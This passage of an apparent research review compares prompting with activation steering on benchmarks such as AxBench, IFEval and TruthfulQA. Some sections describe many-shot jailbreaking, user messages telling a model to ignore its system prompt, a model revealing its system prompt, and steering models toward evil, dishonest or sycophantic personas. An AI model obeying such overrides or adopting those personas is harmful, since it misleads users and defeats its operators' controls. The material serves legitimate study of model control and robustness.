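To see how many examples a coefficient is worth, suppose that c = −6, k = 2, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. (These values are invented.) The log-odds are then −6 + 2α + √N. They reach zero, which is a probability of 50%, when √N = 6 − 2α:

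| α | Log-odds with no examples | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | 64 |
| 0 | −6 | 36 |
| 1 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 replaces 20 examples, and raising it from 1 to 2 replaces another 12. The second increase replaces fewer because it replaces earlier examples, which are more informative.

Combining the two methods can also have abrupt effects. With 16 examples in the prompt, the probability of the trait is 12% at α = 0, 50% at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2. A vector that seems to do nothing on a short prompt could therefore change the model's behaviour once the conversation contains a few examples of the trait. Subtracting the vector makes an unwanted trait harder to bring out, but still possible. At α = −1, a user needs 64 examples instead of 36. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, where a long series of bad examples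 overcomes a model's safety training.

They tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, each followed by the answer that matched the persona. They then measured the probability of the matching answer to a new question. They combined 25 numbers of examples with 29 coefficients and averaged over 100 random sets of examples. To check the formula, they held out some of the coefficients, fitted it to the rest and predicted the results for those held out.

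In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, which needed far fewer examples. The fit was worse, at 0.87, for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science.

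These correlations are high partly because the test was fairly easy. Most of the omitted coefficients lay between ones the researchers had used for fitting, and many of the measured probabilities were close to 1. The formula holds only for moderate coefficients, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas in Llama 3.1 8B and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger coefficients the answers approached chance, however many examples the prompt contained. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

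The account also covers only part of prompting, since these experiments varied the number of examples and not the wording of an instruction. Each answer was a single yes or no, so the experiments couldn't show how the effect varies over a long reply. The results therefore don't conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's. A vector could shift the average answer by a predictable amount and still imitate a prompt poorly from one word to the next.

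### What a prompt can't teach

If prompts and vectors both work by making existing concepts more likely, neither should be able to teach a model something entirely new. Petrov and colleagues tested this for prompts using prefix-tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the text at every layer. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, so a prefix can do everything a written prompt can and more, and any limit on prefixes also applies to prompts.

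Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85% accuracy. Training only a prefix for the same task gave 0%. To sort in ascending order, the model attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that order.

The result was very different when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks, including both kinds of sorting, without indicating which task to do. It did each one about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. Each task's prefix moved the activations into a separate cluster, much as a control vector would.

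Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model that had learned to sort and to add one did both in sequence with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% when the model had to replace each number with a count of how often it occurred, which required new skills. In a related model, a prefix scored 0% on this counting task, while LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights, scored 92% with the same number of trained values.

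How far this applies to large models is uncertain, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. The restriction on attention holds within a single layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also points out, but a prefix that changes one layer's output changes the queries, keys and values in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in real language models and still performed badly, so it attributes their poor performance to something else.

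Petrov and colleagues also predicted that examples in a prompt would probably fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. But Bigelow and colleagues include learning a new language from the prompt in their list of what language models can do. A large model may have general language-learning skills that a prompt can draw on. That would fit the theory, but it would make it hard to tell in advance what counts as new.

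A control vector can change attention in later layers too, but in a more limited way. If h is a token's activation and H is the matrix that combines the query and key weights, the score between token i and an earlier token j is hᵢᵀHhⱼ. Suppose that a user adds αv to both tokens. Ignoring the rescaling of activations, the score becomes

hᵢᵀHhⱼ + αvᵀHhⱼ + terms that don't depend on j

The last terms raise all of token i's scores equally, so softmax cancels them. The remaining term adds αvᵀHhⱼ to the score for token j, the same amount for every token that attends to j. A prompt shifts each token by a different amount, so it can make one part of the reply attend to a word and another part ignore it.

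The Bayesian view implies another limit on prompts. Suppose a model has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. A prompt of seven heads and three tails makes it expect a coin that lands heads about 70% of the time. But no series of flips will make it expect either a 20% coin or an 80% coin and nothing in between, because flips always concentrate its estimate around a single value. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that trained prefixes have the same limit. They improved the model's predictions for a mixture of two coins but couldn't make them optimal, whereas training the weights allows more flexibility.

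### Long conversations

An instruction at the start of a conversation shares the model's attention with all the text that follows. In the attention example, a score of 2 gave the instruction 48% of the attention. If the text grows until the other tokens' exponentials add up to 80 instead of 8, the same score gives the instruction 8%. By contrast, a control vector added at every token applies the same push on the hundredth page as on the first.

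Models do drift from their instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. Li and colleagues proposed fading attention as a cause, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis and suggests that sycophancy may also contribute. *Attractor States* also cites work that found a model's activations move along a particular direction during long conversations. Adding a constant vector doesn't prevent this, because it shifts the activations by the same amount however far they have drifted.

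Xenos and colleagues compared the two methods over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, using five concepts and follow-up questions that required the model to remember the conversation. They counted the replies that both expressed the concept and were fluent:

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Their own steering method | 93% | 80% |
| Linear-AcT, the best of the other steering methods | 52% | 37% |

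With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept. With their method, the share of replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the losses must have come from fluency. Their method is more elaborate than a plain control vector, and the plain vectors in this test did worse than Linear-AcT. So these results are no reason to replace a system prompt with a plain vector in long conversations.

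Steering can also weaken over a long conversation. *DIAL* (2026) trains a steering method on single replies and then applies it to every token of a ten-turn conversation. From the second turn on, the method scored 0.65 points lower than it did when the same AxBench requests were asked separately. AxBench scores replies from 0 to 2, so this is a large loss. Training on longer conversations reduced it. A coefficient that works for single replies should therefore be tested again on conversations as long as the ones users will have.

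### Running cost and inspection

An instruction takes up part of the context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. A 50-token instruction takes up little of it, but repeating the instruction in each of 20 turns to prevent drift takes 1,000 tokens. Examples take up more. At 40 tokens each, the 128 examples in Bigelow and colleagues' longest prompts would take about 5,000 tokens, and the model has to attend to them when it generates each token of the reply.

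A control vector takes up no space in the context window. In the smallest GPT-2, adding one takes 768 additions per token at each steered layer, while the layer performs about 7 million multiplications. The replacement model also computes w·h, which takes 768 multiplications. Most of the work comes earlier, in making the vector and finding a coefficient. A prompt therefore takes less work for a few requests, but a vector can save computation when it replaces a long prompt in a very large number of them.

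A prompt is much easier to inspect than a control vector. Anyone can read an instruction and notice, for example, that it asks for short answers as well as honest ones, whereas a vector's numbers mean nothing to a reader. However, the vector performs a simple operation, and a researcher can measure exactly what it adds to the activations at each token. A prompt's effect on the activations depends in a complicated way on everything else in the context.

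A vector that copies a prompt's effect may not explain how the prompt works. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered all layers, their constant and token-specific methods both produced activations close to the prompted ones, but the two sets of vectors were not very similar. Each layer's vector had adapted to the vectors in the other layers. They recommend studying a single layer by replacing the prompt's effect in that layer alone and leaving the prompt in place everywhere else.

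People who deploy a control vector should keep the contrastive pairs, the layer and the coefficient with it. The pairs are the closest thing a vector has to readable instructions, and a reviewer can check them for confounds.

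## Which gives better control in direct tests?

Prompting controls a model better than the usual kind of control vector, which is a difference in means added at one layer. Since 2025, researchers have closed most of the gap by training the vectors and adding them at every layer, and some of these vectors now score higher than a prompt.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced the AxBench benchmark in *AXBENCH*, and several later studies use it. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and eight ways of steering activations on the same tasks. The researchers steered two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters) at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma 2 9B (about 9 billion) at layers 20 and 31. They sampled 500 concepts for each of the four combinations of model and layer. Most concepts were subjects or kinds of word, such as "terms related to apple trees", and few were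 character traits.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies to other requests. The researchers computed the difference in means between the two groups and scaled it to length 1. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

The researchers then tested each concept on 10 everyday requests. Each steering method produced replies of up to 128 tokens at 14 different strengths. For each concept, they picked the strength that scored best on five of the requests and reported its score on the other five. Prompting has no strength to choose, so they scored one reply per test request.

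| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |

Scores are on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so its score varies between columns mainly because each column has its own list of concepts. In each model, difference in means scored about half as high at the later layer as at the earlier one.

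### What the score punishes

A language model judges each reply on how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
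| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

A zero on any one measure makes the whole score zero, so a good answer that never mentions apple trees scores the same as a fluent paragraph about apple trees that ignores the request. A vector that is too weak or too strong can produce a zero. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that relevance fell with every method as they increased the strength.

A low average mostly reflects how many replies received a zero. If all the remaining replies scored 1.5, prompting's averages at layer 20 would mean that 49% of replies received no zero in the 2B model and 72% in the 9B model. For difference in means, the figures would be 12% and 21%.

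Prompting a small model seems to fail mainly because the model leaves the concept out. Heyman and Vandeputte report that prompting the 2B model scored an average of 0.719 for the concept, 1.760 for relevance and 1.072 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.04, but the overall score was 0.720 because the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of each reply's three scores before averaging across replies.

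### Why did difference in means do so badly?

In AxBench, the positive and negative replies answer different requests and come from different models, unlike the contrastive pairs that Panickssery and colleagues or Vogel used. A vector for apple trees may therefore include the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. For a concept about programming, the positive requests all involve code, while 70% of the negative ones are ordinary text.

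The data can't be the whole explanation, because ReFT-r1 used the same examples and scored two to three times as high. ReFT-r1 is trained to change the model's output, whereas difference in means only has to separate the two groups of examples. Difference in means averaged 0.942 on a test of recognising whether a text contained a concept, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.929 for a prompted language model. A linear classifier scored 0.940 on the same test, but its direction scored only 0.098 for steering. Zou and colleagues had also found that logistic regression classified well but steered poorly in Llama 2.

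The PCA result is weak evidence about the method Zou and colleagues used. Wu, Arora and colleagues ran PCA for AxBench on the positive activations alone, so centring removed much of what those activations share, including the concept.

### Training a vector on preferred replies

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of replies to the same request, where one reply includes the concept and the other doesn't. Their method, RePS, adjusts v to increase

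Δ = (β / n_c) log P(y_c | x, with αv added) − (1 / n) log P(y | x, with αv added)

Here y_c is the reply with the concept, y is the plain reply, and n_c and n are their lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model finds y_c much less likely than y. For example, the unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a reply that does mention it gets a large weight. A second term trains the reverse case, in which removing the direction from the activations should make the plain reply more likely.

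On the layer-20 concepts, these vectors scored 0.606 in the 2B model and 0.892 in the 9B model, more than twice the scores of difference-in-means vectors. Only a small part of this improvement came from comparing two replies, since vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained only to make the concept replies more likely scored 0.568 and 0.788.

AxBench had already included a vector with that simpler kind of training, and it scored 0.001 and 0.024. The newer study drew α at random from a fixed list during training, so the vector had to work at several strengths. It also searched for the best layers, learning rate and other settings, with 72 runs for each method. These practical details seem to have mattered far more than the choice of objective. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also makes strength part of training by learning the steering factor together with the vector.

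Wu, Yu and colleagues then tested 100 concepts on Gemma 3, a newer model family, allowing replies of up to 768 tokens. Prompting was still clearly ahead, scoring 1.486 in the 12B model and 1.547 in the 27B model, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 for the vectors. The set-up had changed too much to compare these scores with the Gemma 2 ones.

### Keeping a concept out

Subtracting the same vectors can suppress a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the requests to call for the concept, then either subtracted the vector or added a system prompt telling the model to avoid it. They replaced the concept score, c, with 2 − c, so that leaving the concept out scored highest. Prompting again scored higher, with 1.258 against 1.031 in the 27B model.

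The result changed when the user tried to override the system prompt. For this test the researchers chose 20 rules that a program can check and wrote user messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt:

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Subtracting the vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

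The system prompt protected larger models less well, which the researchers attribute to better models also following the attacker's instructions better. The user can't tell the model to disregard a vector, because a vector isn't an instruction. But a vector can still fail if it is applied at a poor layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the 0.561 of a system prompt placed first.

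A second attack filled the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector resisted the attack much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, and about as well as one placed after it. However, the model sometimes revealed the contents of the system prompt when it was placed last.

### Copying a prompt at every layer

The highest AxBench scores for vectors come from Heyman and Vandeputte, whose models learn to reproduce what a prompt adds to the activations. On the layer-20 concepts, the results so far compare as follows:

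| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS vector, one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Constant vector trained to copy a prompt, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-specific vector trained to copy a prompt, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

It is surprising that a vector can outperform the prompt it imitates. One likely reason is that a stronger model wrote the training replies on AxBench, so a vector for Gemma 2 2B can learn from better examples than Gemma 2 2B produces when prompted.

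The improvement came from the concept score, which in the 2B model rose from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064 with the token-specific vector. Relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427. In the 9B model, relevance fell much less, from 1.858 to 1.743, but the overall gain was also much smaller. A user who cares more about getting a relevant answer than about the concept might still prefer prompting, particularly with the smaller model.

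With single-layer steering, the better training objective depended on the model. In the 9B model, a constant vector trained to copy the prompt's activations scored 0.903, while one trained to make replies expressing the concept more likely scored 0.633. The order reversed in the 2B model, where the scores were 0.311 and 0.504, so neither objective is a safe default.

Heyman and Vandeputte also cite HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a separate network generates the change to the activations from a written steering instruction. It scored 0.742 and 1.091 on the two models, slightly above prompting on both.

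### The case for sparse autoencoders

CorrSteer's features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is a feature with its own direction. A user steers by fixing one feature at a high value, which adds its direction to the activation. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features scored only 0.151 and 0.191 on the layer-20 concepts. This disappointed many researchers who had hoped to find ready-made control vectors this way.

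Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features had the wrong labels. An autoencoder's features have no names, and the AxBench labels came from a language model's descriptions of the text that activates each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. After removing features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

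They used an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B that rewrites each activation as about 131,000 numbers, of which only about 10 are non-zero. With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6). But prompting stayed ahead. It had improved too, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than many of the automatic labels. The gap nearly disappeared on the concept score alone, so much of prompting's remaining lead must have come from relevance or fluency.

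Part of the improvement may come from choosing easier cases. AxBench sampled its features at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the 50 that matched a tag best. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength for each feature, but this can't explain the difference, because AxBench reports doing the same for every concept. That contradicts their statement that AxBench used one strength for all features.

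Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend replacing prompts with feature steering in products. They call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature represents.

### Personas at equal coherence

Stronger steering makes replies less coherent, so a fair test has to compare a vector and a prompt at the same level of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the coherence of prompted replies, then searched for the coefficients at which a vector's replies were just above and just below that level. They then interpolated between the two trait scores. For example, if the trait score was 60 at a coherence of 92 and 70 at a coherence of 88, they would report 65 for a target of 90.

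They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and making up facts) with 20 questions per trait and 10 replies to each. The average trait scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained token-specific vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
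| Trained constant vector, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained token-specific vector, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama 3.2 3B, training the constant vector raised its score by 28.5 points, and using a trained vector at every layer raised it by another 38.4. The second change also gave the larger gain in the other two models, at 41.2 and 34.8 points. Adding the same vector at every token is therefore not the main limitation of difference in means. With one vector per layer, constant vectors can express these personas as well as a prompt does.

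A plausible reason is that a vector at a single layer has to produce the whole effect by itself, so it needs a large coefficient, which harms the text. With vectors at every layer, each one can be small, and training can adjust them to work together. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison doesn't include untrained difference-in-means vectors at every layer, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit is possible without training.

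The scores also depend heavily on the coherence limit. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80, the difference-in-means vector in Qwen scored 74.8 instead of 34.8. A user who can tolerate some rambling therefore gets much better results from a simple vector than those in the table.

### Format instructions, and using both methods

Prompting did better than control vectors on IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply follows an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" or "include two sections". Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors for 12 types of format instruction and kept the coefficient at 1. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction. It shows results for vectors trained to make successful replies more likely, which in most cases worked better on this test than vectors that copied the prompt's activations.

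| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no vector | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Constant vector, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific vector, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt + constant vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
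| Prompt + constant vector, all layers | 86.0 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| Prompt + token-specific vector, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Used without an instruction in the prompt, each kind of vector in the table did worse than prompting in at least three of the four models. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five instruction types that include a detail such as the number of sections, the token-specific vector at all layers beat prompting by 5 to 11 points in three models, but prompting still did better in Gemma 2 9B.

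A prompt and a vector together usually scored higher than either alone. The one exception in the table is the constant vector at all layers in Gemma 2 9B, which lowered the prompt's score from 85.7 to 84.8. The best combination added a token-specific vector at one layer and scored 7 to 24 points higher than the prompt alone.

The constant vector at one layer did almost nothing for Phi-3-mini by itself but raised the prompt's score from 72.5 to 78.9. Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which a vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, explains part of this, because a small addition changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0 or 100%. But the addition needed to go from 72.5 to 78.9 would also have raised the score without the prompt from 11.9 to about 16, which didn't happen. The vector may help the model follow an instruction but be too weak to produce the behaviour without one.

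Combining the methods reduced coherence. With the token-specific vector at one layer, coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 in Mistral and from 88.6 to 84.5 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 94.8 to 94.6 in Gemma 2 9B. A larger vector effect also isn't always better. In Phi-3-mini, adding the constant vector at all layers lowered coherence by 5 points, while the token-specific vector lowered it by 2.4 and got the model to follow the instruction more often.

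These tests kept α at 1 even when the prompt already contained the instruction. A smaller coefficient might have preserved more coherence, so anyone who adds a vector to a working prompt should calibrate the coefficient with that prompt in place.

### The study in *Science*

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which Daniel Beaglehole and three co-authors published in *Science* in 2026, makes a stronger claim for vectors. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, they write that "steering can improve model capabilities beyond standard prompting" and that newer, larger models are easier to steer. Radhakrishnan, a co-author, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to".

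An earlier version of the work describes how the vectors are made. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a non-linear predictor at each layer to tell from an activation whether a prompt contains the concept. They then compute how the prediction changes with small changes to the activation, and find the direction that matters most across the examples:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

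Here f is the predictor, ∇f(hᵢ) lists how fast its output changes with each number in activation hᵢ, and the control vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is M's main direction. If the prediction changes strongly with honesty and not at all with topic, the vector lies along the honesty direction. The researchers repeat the process several times, using M to make each new predictor give more weight to the directions that most affected the last one's output. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

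One steering method adds one vector at every layer, with a coefficient that varies by concept and model. It steered Llama 3.1 8B towards Shakespearean English, dishonesty and combinations of the two. The method also covers programming languages and the score in a product review. Some of these concepts did not respond to earlier contrastive methods.

One comparison with prompting in the early version tests how well each method recognises concepts, rather than how well it steers towards them. On a test of spotting made-up facts, predictors that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations were right 93.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text, was right 65.2% of the time. The predictors had a large advantage because they had learned from over a thousand labelled examples of the same kind. On another test, the predictors scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%, with margins of error of 3 to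 4 points.

The claim about capabilities doesn't contradict AxBench, because a vector could improve a model's answers on some tasks and still be worse than a prompt at getting a named concept into a reply. The general claim that steering can produce effects that prompts can't is harder to establish, because it requires showing that no reasonable prompt works.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Researchers tuned the vectors more than the prompts. For every concept, AxBench chose each vector's strength from 14 options but tried only one machine-written instruction. RePS used another 72 or 168 runs to find good training settings. Someone who read five replies and then rewrote the prompt would probably improve its score, so the benchmark may underestimate prompting.

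Jørgensen and Hansen make the opposite complaint, that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. The complaint matters for judging how well researchers understand a model's activations. For a user who only wants a certain kind of output, that training is a good reason to choose a prompt.

Choosing a strength from five replies is also unreliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of five has a standard error of 0.36, so the search must often pick a poor strength. The average over 500 concepts has a standard error of only about 0.016 if the replies are independent, so the gap between prompting and difference in means is far too large to be chance. The token-specific vector's lead over prompting in Gemma 2 9B, 1.120 to 1.075, is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

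The judging also makes these results less certain. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family wrote the AxBench training replies and scored the results, so a vector trained on those replies could score well partly by imitating a style the judge likes. In the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte used the same judges to select the training replies and to score the final ones. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a small group of Danish students to rate steered text and found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method, though the students rated the text more generously than the judge on some scores. They also found that the judge gave some replies a 0 for the concept even though they plainly included it, which makes the whole score 0. In IFEval, a program checks whether replies follow the instruction, so that part doesn't depend on a judge, but a language model still scores coherence.

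These steering scores all come from models that are small by current standards, the largest being Gemma 3 27B. There is little sign that size alone favours either method. When the researchers steered layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models and a middle layer of the Gemma 3 models, the RePS vectors reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score in all four, from 2B to 27B. The results varied more with the layer. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the vector beat the prompt, 0.756 to 0.698, but at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B it reached only 58% of the prompt's score.

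## Can a vector make a model more truthful than an instruction can?

In most direct comparisons so far, prompting made a model at least as truthful as a control vector did. The main exception is a 2026 test on censored models, where a vector beat an honesty instruction but did no better than a prompt full of examples.

### Three meanings of truthfulness

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. In one test on vgel.me, Mistral said the seventh planet was Saturn, when it is Uranus. If Mistral believed this, its answer was honest but not truthful. Neither a vector nor an instruction can supply a fact the model doesn't have, but both may help when the model has the right answer and gives a wrong one.

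People also call a model truthful when it doesn't flatter the user. This is a separate meaning, because agreeing with a user who is right is both flattering and true.

Testing honesty requires finding out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by asking for a fact in a neutral setting, then asking again under pressure to lie, for example by having the model play a campaign worker on the phone with a voter. The model is dishonest if its second answer contradicts the first, and a wrong belief doesn't count against it. Anthropic used the same test for some of the lies in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples. Most research on control vectors has instead used TruthfulQA, which only checks whether answers are true.

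### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, is a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One example is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, and the true answer is that the seeds pass through the digestive system. In the multiple-choice version, a model scores a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. In the version where the model writes its own answers, one judge model classifies each answer as true or not, and another classifies it as informative or not.

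"I have no comment" counts as true, so a model can get a perfect truth score by never answering. Researchers therefore multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. An invented example with 100 questions shows that this only partly solves the problem:

| | Right | Wrong | No comment | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
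| After steering | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 49% |

The steered model's truth score rises by 20 points, but the share of its answers that are both true and informative falls from 50% to 40%. The product of the truth and informativeness scores hardly changes, so it doesn't reflect this decline.

The benchmark also covers little besides common misconceptions, so a good score is weak evidence that a model doesn't invent references or hide its mistakes. It can't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

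### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to steer a model towards truth. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released the same year, and steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

They ran the model on TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then steered the 48 best of the model's 1,024 heads at every new token:

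x ← x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The coefficient α is the number of standard deviations by which the output is shifted. With the chosen α of 15, the output of a head with a σ of 0.1 shifts by 1.5. The shifts from all the steered heads in a layer add up to one constant vector, so this is still constant steering.

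Li and colleagues compared the method with few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and true answers before the new question. LLaMA-7B had no training in following instructions, so examples were the natural kind of prompt to use. Each method could learn from about 40 of the TruthfulQA questions:

| Method | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
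| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting + steering | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Steering and prompting produced almost the same share of true answers, but all the prompted answers were informative, compared with about 89% of the steered ones (the second column divided by the first). If every uninformative answer counted as true, only about 38% of the steered answers were both true and informative. Steering also left the multiple-choice score almost unchanged, while prompting raised it by nearly 7 points. On written answers, combining the two scored highest, but only slightly above prompting alone.

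The most quoted result comes from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that steering doubled its truthfulness, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Those figures are the product score, but truth alone rose by about as much, from 32.7% to 66.6%, so Alpaca wasn't just avoiding the questions. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, truth rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. For these two models, they used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. They didn't compare these results with those from a prompt.

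As Li and colleagues increased α, the model gave more true answers but also answered "I have no comment" more often. The product score rose and then fell. They recommend a high α for users who are very worried about false answers, and a lower one for users who also want helpful answers.

### Honesty vectors in Llama 2

Zou and colleagues tested honesty vectors on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They compared a fixed vector with contrast vectors, which they computed separately for each input. They also tested a prompt-only method, in which they asked the model to describe how true each answer is by choosing one of seven expressions, then turned the probabilities of those expressions into a score.

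| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed honesty vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Asking the model to rate each answer | 32.2% | 50.3% |

In the 13B model, asking for ratings worked better than the fixed vector and nearly as well as the contrast vector. In the 70B model, asking for ratings raised the score from 29.9% to 59.2%. But this method chooses between given answers, so it doesn't make the model's own writing more truthful. The contrast vector also depends on prompting, because it amplifies the difference that an honesty instruction makes to each input.

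Both groups of researchers concluded that models often have the right answer internally but give a wrong one. In LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues estimated a gap of 40 percentage points between how accurately a classifier could identify true answers from the activations and how accurately the model answered. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the classifier only has to tell true answers from false ones and would be right half the time by guessing, while the model has no such guaranteed minimum score.

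### Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors side by side

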